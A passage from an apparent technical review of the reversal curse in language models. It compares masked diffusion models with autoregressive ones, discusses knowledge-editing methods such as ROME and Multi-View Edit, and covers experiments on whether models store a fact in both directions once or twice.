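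The sentence "Paris is the capital of England" can therefore train a masked diffusion model to predict "England" from "Paris" when "England" is missing, and "Paris" from "England" when "Paris" is missing. *DiffER* (2026) reports that masked diffusion models have a much weaker reversal curse than comparable autoregressive models. Two widely studied masked diffusion models are LLaDA-8B, which its developers trained from scratch, and Dream-7B, whose developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model.

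### From one word order to the other

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that random gaps explain only part of this advantage. Training on "___ is the capital of England" gives the model practice in filling a gap to the left of "England". A reverse query such as "England has as its capital ___" puts the gap on the right, and it isn't obvious why practice with gaps on the left should help with that.

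They look for the reason in a transformer with one attention layer. When the model fills a gap, a visible word B adds this amount to the score of a possible answer A:

a · Y(A, B).

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B supports A, and a is the attention weight from the gap to B. Word order affects only a, because the model uses a relative positional encoding, in which the distance between two words affects the attention weights but not the content that attention moves.

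Jeon and colleagues prove that a training step on "___ is B", with A as the missing word, increases Y(A, B) and decreases B's support for every other answer. Autoregressive training on "A is B" instead increases Y(B, A) and leaves B's support for A unchanged, much as Zhu and colleagues found.

Suppose training has raised England's support for "Paris" to 4, while its support for "London" is 0. If "England" gets an attention weight of 0.5 in the trained word order, "Paris" leads by 2 and is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as "London". If the weight is only 0.2 in the opposite order, the same stored support gives "Paris" a lead of 0.8, which makes it about 2.2 times as likely.

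The reverse query therefore works only if the masked position still attends strongly enough to B. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores for the two word orders are positively correlated on average, but their proof depends on statistical assumptions that they say nobody has established for practical models.

Their small experiments support the explanation more directly. They trained one-layer models on sequences containing a pair of letters, like "d" and "D". The lowercase letter always came first, and filler tokens filled the other positions. With ten-token sequences, the diffusion model supplied the missing lowercase letter 99.3% of the time in the trained order and 43.1% in the opposite order. An autoregressive model learned the trained order almost perfectly but scored zero in reverse.

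Changing only the positional encoding had a large effect on the reverse score. The score fell to 11.5% with an absolute encoding, which mixes a word's position into the content that attention moves. It rose to 99.8% with ALiBi, a relative encoding that adds a distance-based amount to each attention score. The theory predicts this result if reversal depends on storing B's support for A independently of position.

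Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned large models on facts in one word order and tested reverse queries. They required an exact match, and the autoregressive column gives the best score among Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B:

| Training data | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B | Best autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 48.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| Child to parent | 43.7% | 54.0% | 6.9% |
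| T-REx, a set of general facts | 81.5% | 35.0% | 2.8% |

The parents and children come from Berglund and colleagues' data on real celebrities, so a model may already have known some of the pairs. But in both diffusion models, the probability of the right reverse answer rose during fine-tuning, so prior knowledge can't account for the whole result. The theory also covers only the association between two names and doesn't explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child".

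An editing method can lose this advantage, because an edit in the style of ROME never gives the model practice in predicting the subject.

### How LLaDA looks up a fact

Editing methods designed for autoregressive models can work on masked diffusion models with few changes. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) adapted MEMIT, the multi-layer extension of ROME, to LLaDA and Dream. Causal tracing pointed to the early and middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject, as in autoregressive models, and edits there were the most successful.

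Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, investigated what the key at this location contains. They adapted causal tracing by hiding tokens instead of adding noise. In the clean run on LLaDA, only the object was missing. In the corrupted run, the subject was missing too, which removed the information needed to find the object. They then restored parts of the network at the subject's tokens and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

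| Part restored at the subject's tokens | Share of lost probability recovered |
|---|---|
| Attention in the first layer (layer 0) | 0.238 |
| Feed-forward layers 1–8 | 0.781 |
| First-layer attention and feed-forward layers 1–8 | 0.943 |
| All of layers 0–8 | 0.936 |

The first attention layer kept 84% of its effect when the subject's tokens were allowed to attend only to the relation's words, and 21% when they could attend only within the subject.

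Guo and colleagues conclude that LLaDA looks up a fact in two steps. First-layer attention adds information about the wording of the relation to the representation of the visible entity, and the early feed-forward layers then use the combined representation as a key. In "Paris is the capital of ___", the key at "Paris" would include information about "is the capital of". An autoregressive model's causal mask prevents this because those words come after "Paris".

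The restoration scores don't prove that the second step depends on the first. The restored feed-forward outputs may recover the answer because they come from the clean run, in which attention had already added the relation. They recover 0.781 without any help from first-layer attention, which is compatible with the two-step account but would also be expected if they needed little from that layer.

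An experiment on Dream provides better evidence. Guo and colleagues used the hidden state at a film's name in a query to choose among four statements about the film, one each for its director, composer, screenwriter and producer. When the query named one film, they chose the right statement 54.3% of the time. When they removed the information that first-layer attention had carried from the relation's words, accuracy fell to 27.1%, close to the 25% expected from chance. Removing random information of the same size made almost no difference.

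They also replaced the removed information with that from a query about a different relation. The hidden state then selected the statement about that other relation 56.4% of the time, up from 14.9%. After they removed the relation, the hidden state still identified the film perfectly, so the intervention hadn't just damaged the whole representation. The task involves matching statements rather than answering questions from memory, but the result is strong evidence that the relation reaches the entity in the first layer.

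### Why the key depends on the direction

The lookup happens at whichever entity is visible. When Guo and colleagues hid the subject from LLaDA and left the object visible, the object's tokens took over the subject's role. Restoring early hidden states at the object recovered more than 90% of the lost probability.

A forward query about the Paris edit therefore uses a key at "Paris", while a reverse query uses one at "England". These words would have different keys in an autoregressive model too, so much of this difference is unrelated to diffusion. Unlike an autoregressive model, LLaDA can use the key at "England" to fill a gap earlier in the sentence, which gives it a way to answer "___ is the capital of England". But an edit to the key at "Paris" doesn't change what the key at "England" retrieves.

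The wording also matters because the relation is part of the key. "Paris is the political center of ___" produces a somewhat different key from "Paris is the capital of ___", so an edit fitted to one sentence may have less effect on the other.

### One edit for each direction

Guo and colleagues' method, Multi-View Edit, uses this account of lookup to write two associations from one sentence. For the forward edit, it hides the object and finds a value at "Paris" that makes the model predict "England". For the reverse edit, it puts "England" in the object's place, hides "Paris" and finds a value at "England" that makes the model predict "Paris". It then writes each value into the weights with the ROME formula. In the main experiments, both changes go into layer 7.

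To make the edits less dependent on wording, the method also hides 40% or 70% of the relation's words in some copies of the sentence and puts short phrases such as "according to records" before or after other copies. Each direction has a single value that has to work across all its copies and a single key that is the average of the keys they produce, so adding more copies doesn't add more changes to the weights.

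The table shows the results on BAKE, in percentages. The simpler edits use the added phrases but leave the relation's words visible:

| Model and edit | Forward query | Reworded forward query | Reverse-QA | Reverse judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, no edit | – | – | 22.35 | 30.59 |
| LLaDA, forward only | 95.53 | 73.03 | 22.52 | 38.88 |
| LLaDA, forward and reverse | 97.04 | 65.48 | 42.03 | 41.03 |
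| LLaDA, both with masked relations | 98.49 | 84.56 | 63.24 | 55.60 |
| Dream, no edit | – | – | 20.26 | 18.15 |
| Dream, forward only | 94.93 | 88.43 | 20.13 | 32.13 |
| Dream, forward and reverse | 94.10 | 87.45 | 72.97 | 44.12 |
| Dream, both with masked relations | 97.65 | 96.25 | 83.57 | 55.75 |

The forward edit had almost no effect on reverse-QA in either model. Attention in both directions lets the network look up a fact from the object, but doesn't make a forward edit reversible.

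Adding the reverse edit raised LLaDA's score by about 20 points and Dream's by about 53. But this second edit trains the model to go from "England" to "Paris", so "What is the capital of England?" now tests the second edit in different words, rather than whether the model can reverse what it learned. The further gain from masked relations, 21 points for LLaDA and 11 for Dream, therefore shows that the second edit came to depend less on its original wording.

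This gain doesn't come from using more copies. When Guo and colleagues gave both versions 14 copies per direction, LLaDA scored 63.81% with masked relations and 42.03% without them. They measured the 63.24% in the table on the same edits they used to choose the best token position for writing the update. On 1,000 separate edits, the score was 61.00%, so reusing the edits inflated the result only slightly.

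Forward edits did raise the judgment scores, by 8 points for LLaDA and 14 for Dream. This fits the earlier explanation that a judgment question can trigger the forward edit because the question contains "Paris".

### Why the unedited models don't score zero

BAKE's filter normally brings an unedited model's reverse-QA score to zero, but LLaDA and Dream preferred the new answer for about a fifth of the edits even before editing. Guo and colleagues probably didn't filter the edits again for these models, since their position test used 4,694 edits, the size of the whole part of BAKE that includes reverse-QA.

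Baselines of this size would not be surprising without a new filter. For reverse-QA, Guo and colleagues follow the earlier version of BAKE and require only that the new subject be more likely than the old one. A model that had learned neither answer would rank the new one higher about half the time. LLaDA would score 22% if it had learned the old answer in about 56% of cases, always ranked that answer higher in those cases, and chose at random in the rest. The relevant results are therefore the gains over the baseline, which were 41 points for LLaDA and 63 for Dream with the full method.

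The judgment baselines have a different explanation. BAKE's filter compares the two possible answers to the reverse question, but doesn't check whether the model answers "yes" to the reversed statement. A model might rank London above Paris as the capital of England and still answer "yes" when asked whether the capital is Paris, perhaps because it tends to answer "yes" to such questions.

Guo and colleagues therefore argue that BAKE assumed its judgment baseline of zero for autoregressive models rather than measuring it. If they are right, some of the "yes" answers that BAKE attributes to ROME and other methods may predate the edit. The baselines of 31% and 18% for LLaDA and Dream make this a serious concern, though the baselines for Llama-2 and GPT-J can't be inferred from them.

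### Measured trigger strength

Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly queries trigger the edits in LLaDA. Their trigger strength is the quantity s(q) from the ROME formula, the share of the full correction that a query receives. They took the highest value at any position in each query and averaged the results over 1,000 BAKE edits:

| Edit | Average trigger strength on reverse questions |
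|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.08 |
| Forward and reverse | 0.56 |
| Both with masked relations | 0.61 |

The forward edit had a strength of 0.08, close to the 0.1 made up for Rome's key in the earlier example, and its measured effect on the answer was almost zero.

The large increase in trigger strength comes from adding a key at the object. Masking the relation as well raises trigger strength by only another 0.05, but raises reverse-QA by 21 points. In their mathematical account, Guo and colleagues attribute this reverse-QA gain to a key that covers more ways of asking the question. That is hard to accept as the whole explanation when trigger strength rises so little, unless many queries were just below the strength needed to change the answer.

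The masked copies probably also produce a better value, one that leads to the right answer across different wordings. Guo and colleagues found this for reworded forward questions, where trigger strength stayed at 0.61–0.62 while the edit's effect on the answer more than doubled. Questions about other subjects averaged a trigger strength of only 0.03 with or without masked relations, so the broader edit doesn't seem to affect them more.

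### The comparison with autoregressive editors

Guo and colleagues contrast these results with autoregressive editors, which they say gain less than three points on reverse-QA. They took the figures for ROME, MEMIT and BIRD from earlier studies of GPT-J and Llama-2. These range from 0.14% for MEMIT on Llama-2 to 2.90% for BIRD on GPT-J.

ROME and MEMIT made only forward edits in those tests. The appendix is less clear about BIRD. It attributes all the autoregressive gains to "a forward edit", but a table comparing the methods lists BIRD's reverse edit as "explicit". BIRD has a two-way objective but writes only one value, under the subject's key. So none of the three methods made the kind of reverse edit that raised the scores of LLaDA and Dream.

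The diffusion models have no advantage over the autoregressive models when both are edited only in the forward direction, which is the fairer comparison. LLaDA gained 0.17 points on reverse-QA and Dream lost 0.13, while the autoregressive models gained between 0.14 and 2.90 points. These figures still aren't fully comparable because the models and sets of edits differ.

A fair test of the full method would compare it with an autoregressive model given two ROME edits, one from Paris to England and one from England to Paris. The second edit would probably work well. ROME almost always succeeded when Niu and colleagues edited capitals starting from the country, and its edits in BAKE usually carried over to rewordings. An autoregressive model with both edits might therefore match or outperform the diffusion models.

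Masked diffusion models would still have a practical advantage. An editor can get both associations from "Paris is the capital of England" by masking "England" for one and "Paris" for the other. An autoregressive model predicts only what comes next, so the editor has to write the inverse statement, "The capital of England is Paris", before making the second edit. Multi-View Edit requires labels for the subject, relation and object. Benchmarks provide these, but an ordinary sentence may not divide neatly into the three parts.

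### Producing the whole answer

Preferring the right name to one alternative is easier than producing it, especially when the name has several tokens. Park and Jo found that this is a particular problem for edited diffusion models. They tested forward edits on 200 facts for each answer length:

| Tokens in the new object | Llama-3 8B | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | – |
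| 2 | 95% | 60% | 87% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 76% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 73% |

The problem arises because the model fills the gaps one at a time. Suppose an edit changes Lionel Messi's team to Inter Miami. The basic method trains the value to predict "Inter" and "Miami" while both are missing. But when the model generates the answer, it may fill in "Miami" first and then have to predict "Inter" with "Miami" visible, which the value wasn't trained to do.

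To confirm this, Park and Jo took edits after which the model predicted every token of the answer correctly when all were missing, then revealed the first correct token. In 33% to 53% of cases, depending on the answer's length, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong. Their fix reveals random parts of the answer while finding the value, so that the edit also works when the answer is partly complete.

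Park and Jo's method edits only the forward direction, but a reverse edit has the same difficulty when the missing subject is a long name. BAKE's reverse-QA score might not show this difficulty, because it compares probabilities instead of having the model generate the answer.

Guo and colleagues tested written answers to forward questions from another benchmark, QAEdit. Among 2,272 questions that each model had previously answered wrongly, Multi-View Edit made LLaDA's answer fully correct for 17.6% and Dream's for 23.8%, far below the forward scores of about 98% on BAKE. Adding Park and Jo's partly completed answers to the training copies raised LLaDA's score to 35.0%, so the two methods solve different problems and work well together.

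The paper didn't test the combined method on reverse questions with freely written answers. A natural next test would be to ask the edited model "What is the capital of England?", let it write its answer freely, and compare its score with that of an autoregressive model given both edits.

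## Whether a model that answers both ways stores one fact or two

Training on text in both orders, masked training and a second edit in the reverse direction can each produce a model that answers forward and reverse queries. Such a model might store one fact that serves both queries, or two facts that happen to agree. The difference matters when the fact changes. If a model stores a marriage as one fact, correcting its answer about who the husband married also corrects its answer about who the wife married, but if it stores two facts, each needs its own correction.

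### Three objectives and four benchmarks

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for this difference in models trained with three objectives on facts of the form "A > B", where ">" stands for a relation and "<" for its inverse. Their baseline was next-token prediction. Masked language modelling, the objective used to train BERT, usually hides about 15% of the tokens and trains the model to predict them from the text on both sides.

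Masked fine-tuning similarly trains an autoregressive model to predict A from B. Each training text states the fact twice, first with gaps and then in full, as in "___ > B" followed by "A > B", and the model is trained to predict only the full copy. When it predicts A there, B has already appeared in the first copy, so the causal mask doesn't hide B.

In all four benchmarks, the training data give some facts in both directions, so a model can learn that the relations are reversible, but they give the test facts only as "A > B". In Simple Reversal, small models trained from scratch learn facts about 1,000 entities, using 20 relations and their inverses. The training data contain nearly all 40,000 possible statements but leave out the reverse of 200 facts. The other three benchmarks are Berglund and colleagues' invented people and Lampinen and colleagues' nonsense comparisons and hierarchy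 of categories. For these, the researchers fine-tuned BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion).

Next-token prediction scored close to zero on reverse queries. Both masked objectives did better on every benchmark, including these three:

| Benchmark | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% |
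| Invented people | 86.4% | 45.0% |

In the last two rows, the first column shows BERT and the second shows Gemma. The models differ in size, design and pretraining, so the gap between them may have little to do with the training objective.

### Predicting a hidden subject

To find out which part of the training mattered, Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated it without ever hiding A, the subject. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three benchmarks in the table. In masked fine-tuning, the model still had to predict A in the complete copy, but it could now copy the name from the first copy. Reversal therefore requires practice in producing A from B while A is hidden. Ma and colleagues' plain identity statements also let the model copy the name.

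The forward direction has the same requirement. In another test, the researchers hid A and the relation during training but never B. B was in the input at every training step and the model used it to predict A, yet the model scored 0% on completing "A > ___", even though the training statements were in that order.

On Simple Reversal, they also varied which of the three tokens they hid. With masked fine-tuning, every version that sometimes hid A produced some correct reversals. With masked language modelling, hiding A alone was not enough, and only the version that hid both A and B worked reliably.

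The successful models had learned more than an association between A and B. They never completed "B > ___" with A, which would have been false. They also completed "B < ___" correctly for the test facts, although they were trained to predict A only in "___ > B". Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that this could be called a real form of generalization, however the models store the facts.

### All the orders in which a text can be predicted

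Kitouni and colleagues treat the reversal curse as one case of a broader problem, which they call the factorization curse. The chain rule's equality between two orders of prediction extends to longer texts. For three tokens, two of the six possible orders are

p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) = p(x₃) · p(x₁ | x₃) · p(x₂ | x₁, x₃).

A model has the factorization curse if the probability it gives "A is B" depends on whether it predicts A or B first. This usually happens because it learned the text in one order and predicts it badly in another. Next-token prediction on "A is B" trains the model only to predict A before B.

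Their remedy hides a different share of the tokens each time, drawn uniformly between none and all, which amounts to training a masked diffusion model. They compared it with other objectives on made-up pairs of a key and a value, each two tokens long:

| Objective | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100% | 0% |
| Next-token prediction, with a token-by-token reversed copy | 100% | 0% |
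| Masking at a fixed rate of 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Masking at a random rate | 100% | 100% |

The reversed copy failed because it also reversed the tokens within each key. Golovneva and colleagues' reverse training can avoid this by keeping names intact.

Masking 15% of tokens rarely hides a whole name. If each token is masked independently, both tokens of a two-token name are hidden only 0.15² = 2.25% of the time. If the masking rate r is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance is the average of r², or one third. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' tests, BERT-Large did much better with 15% masking than the 2.25% figure would suggest, but it was already pretrained and saw other facts in both directions.

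Random-rate masking is less successful on harder data. On 10,000 fictional biographies, a model trained with it gave the right full name from a birth date 68% of the time, compared with 0% for next-token prediction. This backward score kept rising long after the forward score had reached 100%. On questions about Wikipedia passages, a model with about 100 million parameters scored 11% forward and 7.9% backward, compared with 14% and 4.3% for next-token prediction.

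With random masking, the backward score on Wikipedia rose to 46% when the training questions could include the forward question about a test fact, while next-token prediction reached only 6.2%. Masking sometimes hid the name in a forward question and left the answer visible, so forward questions also served as practice for backward ones.

Kitouni and colleagues thus explain which training makes a fact reversible, but a model could predict the parts of a fact in any order whether it stores the fact once or several times. They do report a hint of common structure, from a two-dimensional plot of the model's representations of the items in their A → B → C chains. After next-token training, the items formed disconnected groups. After random-rate masking, similar steps seemed to lead from one item to the next in both the training and the test chains.

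### What distances and probes can detect

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested for shared storage more directly. They recorded activations inside the feed-forward layers at the point where the model fills in the answer, once for "A > ___" and once for "B < ___". They measured the cosine distance between the two, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. They expected the two activations to be closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts if the model had a single representation of the fact, but had no reason to expect this if it had two separate entries.

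On average over 20 facts, the reverse fact stayed far from the forward fact under both masked objectives. For masked language modelling, each fact with its answer hidden was also compared to the same fact with its answer visible, to see how close two versions of the same fact could be.

Two distant representations could still be linked by a consistent offset, like the one from "man" to "king" in older word vectors. To test this, the researchers subtracted the activations for each reverse fact from those for the forward fact, and trained a linear probe to distinguish these differences from the differences between separate facts. After masked fine-tuning, the probe could not tell reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. After masked language modelling, it mainly confused them with pairs of facts about the same subject.

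They conclude that models trained with either objective store the two directions as separate entries, but that the objectives lead to different organization of those entries. The claim about organization is doubtful because they write in their discussion of the distances that facts about the same subject cluster more strongly after masked fine-tuning, but state the opposite in their conclusion.

They call the study minimal and note that a linear probe could miss a nonlinear link. Probes also show what information someone can read from a network, which may differ from what the network uses.

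A more basic difficulty is that one stored entry need not produce similar activations, because the two queries have different answers. In the family-tree example, Jamie's vector was (1, 0), Jacob's was (0, 1), and the "husband" matrix M had the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying Jamie's vector by M gives (0, 1), which is Jacob. Multiplying M by Jacob's vector gives (1, 0), which is Jamie. These results have a cosine distance of 1, so they look unrelated, yet both depend on the single 1 in M. Changing it to 0 would remove both answers. The difference between the two results also varies from couple to couple, so a probe might find no common pattern.

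The measurements are better evidence against a shared key in the feed-forward layers, because they compare the activations that Meng and colleagues treat as keys. In a one-way memory, two very different keys normally retrieve separate entries. But the model could still use one stored fact for both directions elsewhere, such as in its attention heads, where Kim and colleagues suspect their models store relation matrices. Measuring the same distances in Kim and colleagues' models would show whether the method can detect sharing at all.

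The masking experiments are stronger evidence that the model stores two facts. If learning to predict B from A had stored a fact that the model could also use to get from B to A, hiding A should not have been necessary.

### One entity in two roles

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest why a transformer might store the two directions separately. The binding problem, a long-standing question in cognitive science and neuroscience, is how a brain or network combines scattered information about one thing. A transformer represents a person in its lower layers when it reads their name as the subject of a sentence, and in its upper layers when it prepares to write their name as the answer. Ordinary training does little to make the two representations match. Rome's key and Rome's value in the Eiffel Tower example were mismatched in this way.

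To test this, Wang and Sun first removed the names. They gave each entity one learnable vector, used both when it was the subject and when it was a possible answer. The data had six pairs of inverse relations. It included every fact in both directions for five eighths of the entities, and each fact in only one direction, chosen at random, for the rest.

Standard transformers with 1 to 18 layers then inferred most of the missing facts. Their mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98, where a right answer counts as 1 if it is ranked first, ½ if second, and so on. These scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever of many checkpoints did best on the test facts. Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer model failed at a similar task, but it had only 140 pairs in both orders to learn from, while Wang and Sun's smallest training set covered 2,500 entities.

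This result is better evidence that both directions use one stored fact than success after masked training, because here training on the forward fact alone changed the reverse answer. In masked training, the model practises predicting A from B for the same facts it is tested on.

The effect disappeared when Wang and Sun gave the entities two-token names, like a first and last name, with ten entities sharing each token. Ordinary language models then scored 0.0% on the missing facts at every depth tested.

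They then built a model based on the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), a design proposed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A recognition module turns each name into a vector. A semantic module takes the vectors for the subject and the relation and predicts the vector that the recognition module would produce for the object's name. Training rewards predictions that are closer to the right entity's vector than to those of other entities in the same batch. The same kind of vector therefore represents a person as either subject or object.

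This model could reverse facts without any reversed copies of them, although its mean reciprocal rank fell as it became deeper:

| Semantic layers for each recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

Wang and Sun attribute the decline to entanglement, which occurs when learning about one entity also changes another. Suppose α and β are the activations that two names produce in the last recognition layer, and g and h are the gradients for the two entities' vectors, a and b. In simplified form, a training step with learning rate η changes a by

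Δa = −η [(α · α) g + (α · β) h].

If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then α · α = 2 and α · β = 1. The correction meant for b therefore also affects a, with half the weight of a's own correction. Names that share a token are likely to overlap in this way, and reversal got worse when more entities shared each token.

Widening the network helped only slightly. Replacing part of the recognition module with a memory layer helped much more, even though the two versions had almost the same number of effective parameters. The memory layer in effect gives every name its own vector. Ordinary language models with memory layers still failed, which suggests that separating the entities helps only once each entity has a consistent representation.

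Wang and Sun acknowledge that their design relies on information a real model would have to learn. It specifies where each entity's representation is, and its memory layer assumes that every name belongs to a different entity, so it would have trouble with a person who has two names. They also say that earlier remedies do not store the two directions as one fact, but they don't measure how those models store facts.

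### Editing one direction after training on both

A researcher could distinguish between these possibilities by training a model on a fact in both directions, editing only the forward direction, and then asking the reverse query. For example, suppose a model has learned both directions for two couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dan. The researcher edits the model to name Dan as Alice's husband, then asks it who Dan's wife is and who Bob's wife is.

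| Account | Expected effect on the reverse answers |
|---|---|
| Two entries | Dan's wife is still Carol, and Bob's wife is still Alice. |
| One shared entry | Alice becomes likelier as Dan's wife and less likely as Bob's. |
| Factorization | The answers change reliably only if the edit also trains the model to predict Alice from Dan. |
| Binding | The answers stay the same in an ordinary language model but change in one that represents each person consistently in both roles. |

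The edit must not train the model to predict Alice's name when it is hidden, because that would teach the reverse direction separately. Asking about Bob matters because it would measure any loss of the old link to him, even if Carol remained the top answer for Dan. If entanglement is a problem, the edit may also change the model's answers about people with names similar to Alice's.

Kim and colleagues in effect ran this test on small models, since the marriages they edited came from families with complete facts. Editing a marriage in one direction also changed the reverse in models with a bilinear structure, which is a form of shared storage, but seldom did in the others. Training on both directions can therefore produce either one stored fact or two.

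For pretrained models, there appears to be no published version of this experiment with known training in both directions. The closest large experiment is BAKE. Its filter shows that a model knew the old reverse answer, but not whether it had learned the edited fact in both orders. Most BAKE edits failed to make the new reverse answer more likely, which Xu and colleagues attribute to one-way encoding rather than merely a failure of recall. Calderon and colleagues favour the recall explanation because of their multiple-choice results.

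Facts about capitals are probably the best existing substitute, because pretraining data almost certainly state them in both orders. Niu and colleagues edited 234 facts that started from the city and 703 that started from the country or state, and no more than about a third of the ROME edits held in reverse. Guo and colleagues found that in masked diffusion models, which also learn in both directions, forward edits barely affect answers to reverse queries. These results are consistent with two stored entries, but a ROME-style edit could also miss a single shared entry.

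Fine-tuning is more informative because Kim and colleagues used it to make the edits that carried over. In BAKE, fine-tuning one layer of Llama-3 8B succeeded on 96.41% of forward queries but only 0.26% of reverse ones. This suggests that the pretrained model lacks the shared structure of the successful family models, though Kim and colleagues tried every layer and used much smaller models.

A researcher could settle part of this by fine-tuning a pretrained model on invented couples in both orders, then editing one direction, one layer at a time. Running the same procedure on one of the bilinear family models would check that it can detect a shared entry. If the edits carried over to the other direction in the bilinear model but left the pretrained model's answers about both Dan and Bob unchanged, that would be good evidence that the pretrained model had stored each marriage twice.
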